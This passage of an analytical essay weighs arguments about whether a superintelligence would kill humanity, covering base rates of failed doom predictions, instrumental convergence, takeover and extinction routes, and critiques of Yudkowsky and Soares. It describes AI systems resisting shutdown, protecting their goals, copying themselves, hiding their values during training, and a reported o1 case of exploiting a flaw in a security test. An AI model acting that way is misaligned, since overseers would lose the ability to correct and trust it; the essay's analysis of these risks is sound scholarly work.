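### The life cycle of a predicted apocalypse

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 Palladium essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, looks for what these predictions have in common. According to the essay, popular fear that technology would end civilisation began only after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Bombers did attack European cities in the Second World War, but the cities recovered. The war killed about seven percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century.

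Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern in fears about nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion and global warming, and now in fears about AI. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they are careful to state. Journalists and activists spread the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually even though no one has refuted the original argument.

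A true warning would probably follow most of the same course, because how a fear spreads depends very little on whether it is correct. Specialists would raise the warning first, newspapers would drop their caveats, and people might tire of it before the danger arrived.

Landau-Taylor's more pointed complaint is that in each scare, people leap from "possible in principle" to "soon". That is a good objection to anyone who claims to know when superintelligence will arrive, but it has less bearing on what a superintelligence would do, since people who get the date wrong can still be right about the outcome. He also grants that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that the destructive power of technology keeps growing.

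### What a list of false alarms can prove

The blogger algon33 recalls that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. Taken literally, the comparison fails, because coffee turning out fine doesn't show that AI, or anything else people worry about, will too. Three more sensible arguments might lie behind it, some better than others.

The coffee example might be a counterexample, meant to remind us that frightened people can be mistaken. They can, but the example refutes only someone who thinks warnings are always right. People who fear AI have a similar example. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Stuart Russell tells this story as a caution against calling superintelligence impossible. It shows that an eminent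 expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but experts were right that perpetual motion is impossible, so the story is about as weak a piece of evidence as the coffee example.

In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard argues that we should distrust forecasts of an AI apocalypse because a 1937 report for President Roosevelt missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and computers. But past failures to foresee new technologies are no reason to expect fewer surprises. Howard also wrote, in response to a 2017 speech by Elon Musk, that nobody was trying to build a general AI because demand was for specialised ones, but that is no longer true.

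The comparison might instead be a warning about bias. Lewis and Landau-Taylor both say that stories of doom attract large audiences, which is surely true and a reason to check such stories carefully. But people also tend to ignore unwelcome news, especially when they profit from carrying on. Commercial interest can also lead people to spread fear. In the 1880s Thomas Edison campaigned to frighten the public about alternating current, which his competitor was selling. To correct for bias, we would need to know whether people are more inclined to exaggerate or to dismiss the danger of AI, which is about as hard to work out as the original question.

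The best of the three arguments is about the base rate, meaning how often predictions of this type have come true. It can work only if the sample of predictions is fair. A sceptic who looks for false alarms would find plenty even if half of all alarms were justified.

Scoring the cases fairly is difficult too. Lewis's list of failed prophecies includes a pundit's remark in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, which he contrasts with a Covid-19 death toll of 7 million. That figure includes only officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimates about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was not far off. As algon33 points out, many of the warnings that people now laugh at came partly true. Coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise, and mechanical looms did put textile workers out of work. The benefits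 may well have outweighed the harms, but that would not make the warnings false.

### Putting a number on the record

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record into a probability. Let p be the unknown rate at which predictions of some kind come true, and suppose that before looking at any cases we think every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. If n predictions have then all failed, the probability that the next one comes true is

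∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If s of the n predictions came true, the answer is (s + 1) / (n + 2). Twenty failures in a row give 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. That is low, but few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing.

The result depends on which cases are included. The totals of 50 and 10 in this table are made up for illustration, and the other rows use cases already described.

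| Cases admitted | Predictions | Came true | Estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology scares of every kind, down to coffee and trains | 50 | 0 | 1/52, about 2% |
| Collapse of civilisation or worse (Baldwin, Russell, Ehrlich, Y2K, nanotechnology) | 5 | 0 | 1/7, about 14% |
| Human extinction only (Russell, Yudkowsky in 1999) | 2 | 0 | 1/4, 25% |
| Warnings of serious harm, counting those that proved right | 50 | 10 | 11/52, about 21% |

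The top row is the most reassuring but the least relevant. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel would drive passengers mad, but no prominent figure seems to have thought that trains would kill everyone. The more closely the cases resemble the fear about superintelligence, the fewer there are and the higher the estimate.

The estimate rises mainly because of the starting assumption. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule gives one half, which is a strange starting estimate for the chance that the world ends. Someone who started at one in a hundred, and held that view as firmly as if they had already watched 98 predictions fail, would use 1/(n + 100) instead. Five more failed predictions would lower their estimate from 1 percent to about 0.95 percent. So with only a handful of relevant cases, the result depends mostly on the starting assumption.

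The rule also assumes that every prediction of disaster has the same chance of being right. If technology grows more destructive over time, as Landau-Taylor accepts, then older failed predictions are weaker evidence about the next one. For example, nobody reassured the physicists working on the atomic bomb by telling them that the atmosphere had never caught fire before. The base rate can reasonably lower the confidence of someone who was nearly certain of doom because the argument sounded good, but it can't show that the danger is negligible.

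### The record that survivors see

No prediction of human extinction has come true. If one had, nobody would be alive to record it, so people looking back would always find a record without extinctions, however dangerous the past had been.

If civilisations on a thousand planets each faced ten dangerous technologies in turn, and each technology had an even chance of killing everyone on the planet, about one civilisation would survive on average. Its historians would look back on ten alarms and conclude that all ten were false. Historians on another thousand planets, where the technologies were harmless from the start, would conclude the same thing. So historians can't tell from their list of false alarms which kind of planet they live on.

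A serious reply is that nearly all the historians live on the safe planets, so a historian who doesn't know which group they belong to should bet heavily on the safe one. On that view, our own survival is good evidence that the past dangers were small, and Bertrand Russell's odds fall by the full factor of four. Others answer that we could only have found ourselves alive, so our survival isn't evidence about the risk. Philosophers still disagree about which view is right.

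Survivorship bias distorts the record only when the feared outcome is extinction, or something close to it. If the famine Ehrlich predicted had come, billions of people would have survived to record it, so its failure to arrive is ordinary evidence against him. The record is hardest to interpret in the cases most like the extermination of humanity by a superintelligence. The moa of New Zealand had survived every danger until people landed, so their record of survival would not have predicted their extinction.

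The history of nuclear weapons includes narrow escapes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an officer on a Soviet submarine refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. *Time to extinction of civilization*, an online article, uses the 21 years between those two crises to estimate a roughly 11 percent chance, over the next 40 years, of a nuclear war that kills 98 percent of humanity. A single interval is far too little data to support that figure. Still, the near-misses make it harder to dismiss fear of nuclear war as a false alarm, and Lewis himself calls nuclear weapons the one technology with the potential for existential catastrophe. If he is right, the list of panics that "all" proved wrong includes at least one danger that was real but hasn't happened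 so far.

### Dangers that people played down, and warnings that worked

Other warnings about dangerous technologies proved correct. In 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol in New Jersey went mad and died, and doctors soon warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The manufacturers insisted that the amount of lead in exhaust was harmless. Leaded petrol damaged children's brains for decades, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

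Soviet engineers learned in 1983 that lowering the control rods into a reactor of the Chernobyl type could briefly increase its power. Officials did not properly warn reactor operators. In April 1986 the Chernobyl operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the rods, and the reactor exploded. In both cases some experts knew about the danger, and people with a stake in the technology kept it in use. Neither disaster came close to threatening humanity, so they are evidence about how institutions treat warnings, not about how bad AI could be.

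Other warnings helped prevent the harm they predicted. Chemists reported in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. Landau-Taylor counts this, along with smog and acid rain, among the problems that industry was able to solve, and he adds that most wealthy countries required the clean-up by law. A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards, because the disaster never comes. But anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, so the claim needs evidence in each case. Decades of measurements support it for the ozone layer, and the evidence for Y2K is mixed. Ehrlich's famine prediction can't be defended this way, because he wrote that mass starvation would happen despite any emergency programs.

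### Does AI belong with earlier technologies?

Earlier technologies had no goals. Leaded petrol did enormous damage, but it didn't try to stop governments from banning it, and a bomb in a silo doesn't look for ways around its guards. A superintelligence with its own goals might do both. That would make it more like a hostile state or a second intelligent species than like earlier technologies, and the history of conquests and extinctions would be at least as relevant as the history of technology scares.

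With most earlier technologies, people could also learn from disasters. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the other reactors of the same design. Yudkowsky argues, in Landau-Taylor's summary, that aligning a superintelligence has to succeed on the first try, because nobody could apply the lesson after a takeover. Developers can answer that they are already learning from the failures of weaker systems. That helps only if the lessons carry over to a system that could overpower the people testing it, and we can't tell from earlier technologies whether they will.

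Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI is so different from earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity, which changed almost everything, but over decades. Factories took around forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict. That would give people time to correct errors and keep control of the systems they use.

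The state of AI in late 2026 fits this account only in part. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI, so the first stage of its spread has not been slow. But using a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a hospital or a factory around one, and for that kind of rebuilding the comparison with electricity still looks reasonable. The comparison looks weakest inside AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. These companies can use their own systems to build the next ones without waiting for a regulator or a new factory.

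Slow adoption would also matter less if a system could act without anyone adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will gain that kind of power, so their argument is mainly a reason to doubt that a superintelligence will arrive and overpower us. It offers little evidence about what such a system would want to do with us.

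## Why might a superintelligence that does not hate us kill us?

Few of the people who fear superintelligence expect it to hate us. In a line that Amadori and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "doesn't hate you, neither does it love you," and that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2015 blog post that a machine that wiped us out would more probably be one that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and was pursuing some other goal. Anyone making this argument has to explain how pursuing a goal unrelated to people could kill all of them.

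### How a chess robot could become dangerous

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave one of the best-known early versions of the argument in his 2008 *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He imagines a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot understands the world beyond the chessboard and takes whatever actions it expects to produce the most wins.

A robot built to win at chess will win no more games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If someone changes its goal to winning at draughts, it will win very little chess, so it has a reason to protect its goal. It has a reason to rewrite its own software, because a better algorithm would improve every later game. As Omohundro explains in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it also has a reason to copy itself onto many machines, because losing one then matters less. More computing power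 would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has reasons to survive and get rich, even though nobody gave it those goals. Omohundro thinks that unless its designers were very careful, it would act like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Words like "want" here describe a system's behavior and do not imply that it has feelings. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares describe the chess program Stockfish as wanting to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and usually wins.

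Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named instrumental convergence and listed five sub-goals that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and gaining resources. One of his examples is a system that calculates the digits of pi. It has no interest in people, but it could turn their matter into computers, and they might switch it off. While the system is weak, cooperating with people may be the best way to get more digits. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying us. Years of good conduct would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do once it was strong.

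Bostrom also added qualifications that people often leave out. An agent may not try to gather resources if it can't do so easily. The presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways that he said nobody fully understood.

### Useful power and ruinous power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that even if power would help almost any agent, it doesn't follow that almost any agent would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And an agent that does pursue power may not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe requires that almost any agent would go that far, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for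 the weaker claims.

He is right that there is a gap. But his other values stop him from robbing the bank, and a system that cared only about pi would have nothing to weigh against the robbery. So the objection succeeds only if AI systems end up with something that restrains them as his scruples restrain him, which depends on training.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much we could predict about a system if we knew nothing about its goals. Tarsney models an agent that moves through a tree of choices to a final outcome. He assumes that it maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and he draws its utilities at random so that no outcome is favoured in advance.

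Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, one that keeps three outcomes open and one that leads only to a fourth. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, the first path leads to it with probability 3/4, so most such agents will keep their options open. But if each path leaves two different outcomes open, the odds are even and we can't predict which one the agent will choose. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every choice an agent might face, so the theory will often yield no prediction.

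The result is most informative about an agent that could gain absolute power, because a path from which the agent can reach every outcome is at least as good as any other path, whatever the agent wants. This is worrying because a superintelligence is the agent most likely to have such a path. But the result assumes that an agent's goals are random, and developers don't choose them that way. Tarsney himself is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because alignment may not be very hard.

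### Five ways people could die

*But why would the AI kill us* argues that a superintelligence that gave no weight to living things might burn them as fuel. Soares estimates from memory that burning the life on a square metre of Earth would release roughly as much energy as ten days of sunlight on that area. That is a small gain, so only a system in a great hurry would have reason to burn life for it. Soares thinks the system would be in a hurry, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies permanently out of its reach.

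The sun offers far more energy than the living world. A system that surrounded the sun with collectors and took all its light would freeze the Earth. Some people answer that a system with the sun to use would not bother with the little energy in living things. Soares replies that it can use both, as long as each yields more energy than it takes to collect.

A superintelligence could also kill us by ruining our habitat. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares's essay, finds it much more plausible that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate than that a machine would enclose the sun. Factories could kill us by changing the air, the water or the temperature, even if nothing took our bodies apart.

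A superintelligence might also kill us to stop us from building another one with different goals, which might be a real threat to it. Soares thinks killing us would be easier than watching us closely enough to prevent this. Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced machine civilisation could protect itself from us with a tiny share of its resources. That seems right for a system that already controls the world's industry, but one still fighting for control might not have the resources to spare.

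Christiano thinks fighting is more dangerous to us than plain indifference. A relatively weak AI might kill many people during a takeover by carrying out threats to make the rest back down, or because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless. War between AI systems worries him most. Growing industry a few days faster would hardly change the total resources the AIs end up with, but it may decide which of them gets those resources. Each side might therefore seize the resources people need to survive, even if both would have left us alone in peacetime. An AI could also have preferences that conflict with our survival, such as a wish to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and Christiano ranks this danger above indifference too.

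Soares replied that he doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he expects one system to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, fewer people would die in such wars. But a single secure winner would have little reason to hurry and little to fear from us, so the case for extinction would depend more on the claim that it wouldn't care about people even slightly. Soares accepts that this claim needs a separate argument, and his essay explains only why a completely indifferent system would kill us.

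Several of these routes require no wish to kill anybody. Critch and Tsimerman count unintended omnicide as one of five kinds, and note that humanity must avoid all five to survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists misaligned systems, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competitive deployment as separate pathways that interact. For example, a company might ignore its safety team and release a misaligned system because a competitor is about to release its own.

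### Why training might produce goals with no place for us

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had many surviving descendants, but it gave people hunger, lust, a taste for sugar and a concern for status rather than a simple wish for descendants. These drives worked well enough on the savannah. In a world with contraception and ice cream, people with the same drives have few children and eat badly. Likewise, an AI company that trains a system to be helpful may get one with a mix of drives that produced helpful behaviour during training but produces different behaviour afterwards.

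*Book Review* (2025), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, retells the main illustration from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep users engaged in conversation, and Mink later becomes superintelligent. In the simplest version, it keeps people in cages and makes them chat with delight all day. If Mink turns out to prefer artificial conversation partners, it has no use for the people and kills them. Strange strings of text might also excite its sense of engagement more than any conversation does, as heroin affects people more than ordinary pleasures do. Mink would then spend eternity receiving nonsense. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many such complications at once. They also expect Mink to hide them during training, since a chatbot that admitted to wanting nonsense would soon be retrained.

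Something like this already happens on a small scale. Thorstad describes a simulated robot that was rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but when it reached a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. These programs were very simple, and Thorstad doubts that a system trained on nearly all of human writing would make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, a chatbot that was already outdated, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it understood what people want, but weaker evidence about its motives, because a system like Mink would give the same answer.

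The comparison with evolution has its own weaknesses. Like Carlsmith, Kraus points out that nobody was steering evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, run tests and change course. The magazine editor Clara Collier objects that today's systems learn from human writing, so their faults have been recognisably human. Chatbots flatter, for example, because users like it and the company profits. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she also notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand. She takes this as a sign that the conclusion doesn't depend on the evidence about modern training that the book offers for it. That is a fair criticism of the book, but the conclusion could still be true even though he reached it before that evidence existed.

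Another objection is that a superintelligence's goals may be slightly wrong without being deadly. People's values differ, and most of us don't think it would be a catastrophe if the future reflected a neighbour's values instead of our own. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that a range of values would be acceptable and that training only has to land somewhere within it. She was answering Yudkowsky's older claim that human value is fragile, meaning that a future missing one ingredient, such as our dislike of boredom, might be worthless. She replies that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, yet AI systems trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Omitting a whole ingredient is the kind of mistake a person makes when listing human values from memory.

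The faces are a good reason to expect AI systems to learn our values fairly accurately, but they are less reassuring about a system that pushes those values to an extreme. An image generator produces typical faces. When researchers instead search for the picture that a recognition program rates most highly as a particular object, they often get coloured noise that no person would mistake for that object. Mink's strings of nonsense are another example of the same problem. So small errors are probably harmless in a system that behaves roughly as people do, but could be disastrous in one that searches all possibilities for the highest score.

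Grace also grants an exception to her argument. If training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share our values, its real values could be almost anything. How likely this is matters more than how accurately an honest system would learn our values, and neither the comparison with evolution nor the example of faces helps us estimate it.

### Why not stop at "enough"?

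A system with odd goals might still be harmless if it were easily satisfied. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Yudkowsky, gives several reasons to expect that a superintelligence would not be easily satisfied, a tendency he calls "going hard".

Companies have a commercial reason to build persistent AIs, because they want systems that can cure cancer, and an AI that gives up easily won't. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped and lived harmlessly off a single solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence, because a system that checks its work, backtracks and tries other approaches will solve more of them. Yudkowsky's example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The software that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model found another flaw in the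 test set-up and used it to get the answer.

Even a modest goal may not limit what an agent does. Bostrom considers an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again to be sure, then build better instruments and count them once more. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing it cares about by checking, it never has a reason to stop.

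The obvious remedy is to penalise effort, or to build a system that accepts any plan with, say, a 95 percent chance of success. Yudkowsky answers that such a system might build another that doesn't limit its effort, because that plan also meets the standard. This shows only that the system could build a dangerous successor, since many harmless plans would meet the standard too. Yudkowsky also argues that a goal with limits on space, time and effort is more complicated than one without them, so training is more likely to produce at least one drive that has no limits. The strength of this argument depends on how strongly training favours simple goals, which nobody has measured for systems of this kind.

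Grace doubts that useful systems have to be maximisers. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20 degrees without trying to secure its power supply. Between a thermostat and a perfect maximiser are many systems that reliably promote some result but don't seize every opportunity to promote it further. An AI that helps to run Walmart could plan, forecast and negotiate like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and never consider manipulating the brains of all its customers. Companies have a motive to prefer such systems. If maximisers are dangerous whenever their goals are slightly off, they will also cause smaller surprises along the way that customers dislike. Employers likewise often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

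Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would turn themselves into maximisers whatever their makers preferred, because a system that could edit itself would notice when its preferences were wasteful and fix them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and money travelling in circles. Grace accepts that there is some pressure in this direction but not that it must succeed. She imagines an agent that ranks apples above bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and ranks oranges above pears and pears above apples. Suppose it notices a conflict over oranges and pears, and lowers oranges to the level of pears. It now ranks bananas above oranges, and its preferences are still circular.

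How far ahead a system cares about the future also affects whether it has reason to seek power. Omohundro's robot seeks money and copies of itself because it cares about all its future games. A robot that cared only about winning its current timed game would gain nothing by acquiring them. Grace suspects that most customers will want results within years, not centuries, so there may be little demand for systems with very long-term goals. But a few years might be long enough for a takeover if one could happen quickly.

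In 2022, Grace thought it possible that people would mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, like an image generator, but companies now sell agents that work on their own for long periods. Her more basic point still holds, because an agent can work hard for a week on its assigned task without caring about anything beyond it. Whether training can reliably produce agents that are persistent only within their task is an open question, and the o1 test is a small piece of evidence that persistence doesn't automatically come with that limit.

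### How certain is doom?

Most reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* take the danger it describes seriously but object to its confidence. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, accepts that most large projects of a superintelligence would kill us as a side effect unless it wanted to protect us. The reviewer, a parent, also compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to small children's plans for stealing biscuits, which fail because the children can't imagine all the ways their parents will find out.

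She thinks the book barely defends two of its assumptions. The first is that nobody could build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. Many people hope for something like a much better ChatGPT, which would help cure cancer and have no further goals. If that is possible, a superintelligence need not be an agent like the chess robot. The second assumption is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She doesn't think either is clearly false, but she thinks a case for near-certainty has to prove both.

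Kraus focuses on how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to three kinds of engineering that leave little room for error. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, a nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and a secure computer has to withstand attackers who look for its weakest point. Kraus replies that comparisons can mislead, and that Yudkowsky and Soares admit in their book's online supplement that some of theirs make alignment look easier. He puts more hope in using AI systems to do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Their first point assumes that AI systems will become able to find useful ideas and to defeat humanity at the same time. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a period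 in which they can do only the first.

Collier's main complaint is about how fast AI would improve. Older versions of MIRI's argument included a sudden jump from AI below human level to AI far above it, and she finds only two sentences on this in the introduction. She argues that without a jump, people would have more than one chance to get alignment right. In response to an early version of her review, Yudkowsky said his argument doesn't depend on a jump. The online supplement relies instead on his argument that alignment has to succeed on the first try, and compares earlier safety tests to testing a spacecraft only on Earth before sending it to Mars.

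Both seem partly right. However gradual progress is, some system will be the first that could defeat us, and no earlier test can reproduce that situation exactly. But if progress is gradual, that system will closely resemble the last one that couldn't defeat us, so what people learned from the earlier system is more likely to apply to it. A superintelligence could therefore be dangerous even without a sudden jump in capability, but without one it is much harder to defend the claim that it would almost certainly kill us.

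The book's fictional takeover also assumes a careless world. By the end of its training, the AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Yet Kraus notes that its makers do no real safety testing and that no country has meaningful AI regulation. In reality, companies already test their models for dangerous behaviour, though imperfectly, and Europe has an AI law. That makes Sable's easy takeover less realistic, though tests and laws help only if they are good enough.

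### Could anything kill everyone?

Killing all humans is much harder than killing most of them. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that has long studied nuclear war, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They examined whether an AI could succeed through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

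They concluded that a nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would most likely leave survivors, and that people could also survive an acceleration of ordinary climate change. They couldn't rule out extinction through disease or through a deliberate and far larger change to the climate, though either would be immensely difficult to cause. Killing 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

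According to the study, to cause human extinction an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create such a system, perhaps without meaning to. He therefore calls extinction difficult to achieve but not absurd, and he opposes halting AI development over this risk.

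*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, argues that the team examined the wrong event, since conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The Dutch example understates how many deaths a conquest takes, since the German army had also invaded, but the main point holds, because scattered survivors are much more likely to outlast a temporary disaster than a ruler who stays in power.

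Even an AI in control would still depend on human industry. Its computers would need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which millions of people in many countries supply. An AI that killed them all too early would soon break down. This is a strong reason to expect a self-interested AI to keep people alive for a while. That protection would end once robots could run the mines, the power stations and the factories that make more robots. Companies are working on such robots for ordinary commercial reasons.

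There may also be limits to what thinking alone can achieve. Grace imagines a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American benefits from accumulated knowledge and cooperation, which also gave humans power over other animals. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and still took several years after John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest of them, joined. An AI somewhat more intelligent than any person might speed up one research project considerably and still be far less capable than society as a whole. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

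This counts against the idea that a single, slightly superhuman system would take over in a week. It is a weaker objection when millions of copies of a system share what they learn, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. *The problem* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human. Go is an unusually favourable case because the program could practise against itself as fast as its computers allowed, whereas chemistry and engineering require experiments, which take time. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would simulate much of the work, extract more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that the gains could be very large, but thinks that a moderately superhuman system might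 still find the most exotic inventions difficult.

### An economy is not a single event

RAND's team looked for an attack that could kill everyone. A machine economy that grew without regard for people could endanger us without any plan to exterminate us, so it would not meet the first of the study's four requirements. People also couldn't survive it by hiding until it was over, because even a remote community that could isolate itself from a disease would be exposed to changes in the planet's temperature.

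A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so our waste heat is negligible. Suppose machines ran on fusion or some other source that added heat beyond what sunlight provides, and energy use doubled every year from today's level. It would reach about 10,000 terawatts after nine years and equal the absorbed sunlight between twelve and thirteen years from now.

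A planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed:

T₂ / T₁ = (P₂ / P₁)^(1/4)

Doubling the heat therefore raises the temperature by a factor of about 1.19. The Earth's average surface temperature would rise from about 288 kelvin (15°C) to about 342 kelvin (69°C), before counting further effects such as extra water vapour. Nobody could live or grow food outdoors. At a more familiar growth rate of 2 percent a year, this would take more than four centuries.

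A few people might survive in sealed, cooled shelters, but they would need power, machinery and food that the surrounding economy could take from them at any time. The surface would not recover while the growth continued. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the severity of an AI catastrophe depends partly on whether the capacity to recover is preserved, and this kind of catastrophe would remove it.

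The calculation depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Growth might level off because materials run short or because machines can't double their numbers so fast. Heat is also bad for computers, so the machines would have a reason of their own to move heavy industry into space. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough for them to stop the warming. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the machines by closer to a month than a year.

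## Would it leave us alive if doing so cost it almost nothing?

A month's delay sounds small compared with eight billion lives. A superintelligence would also have the rest of the solar system to use, and after that the stars, so many people assume that it would spare the Earth because it easily could. Yudkowsky and Christiano roughly agree about how little it would lose by sparing us, but Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to infer that it would, while Christiano thinks the inference has a good deal of merit.

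### The $77 request

Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the sun with collectors, and we ask it to leave a gap so that the Earth still gets its light. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius. With both distances in metres, the Earth's share of the sunlight is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / (2 × 1.5 × 10¹¹))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

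or about one part in 2.2 billion. In the MIRI essay on the sun, Yudkowsky compares our request to asking Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods magnate with $170 billion, for $77. That is the same share of his wealth, and he could pay it without noticing. He still won't send it to a stranger who writes to ask, because he has no wish to. Likewise, an AI that left the gap would have slightly less energy for everything it does want.

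If the AI did want us alive, our bodies would need little of the solar system's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

Readers who replied to the MIRI essay pointed out that Arnault does give money away, around $100 million by one reader's count, so it would have been correct to predict that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault chooses the causes he gives to. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in $77 gifts to things picked at random, he would fund only about two billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

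Another reader raised what seems a better objection, that we would be asking to keep something we already have. Most people who wouldn't give a stranger $77 also wouldn't kill him for $77. But they refrain because they think killing is wrong, and an AI without that scruple would value the $77 the same in both cases. The comparison therefore refutes the idea that a superintelligence would spare us merely because space is big, which is all Yudkowsky wants it to do. It leaves open whether the AI would have any wish to spare us.

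### What a month's delay would cost

Christiano's reply to *But why would the AI kill us* starts from a similar figure. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing us, mostly by not having to slow its industry to keep the Earth livable.

A rough calculation supports his range. A ship that left now at close to the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away. The expansion of the universe shrinks that limit by about one light year every year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses a fraction

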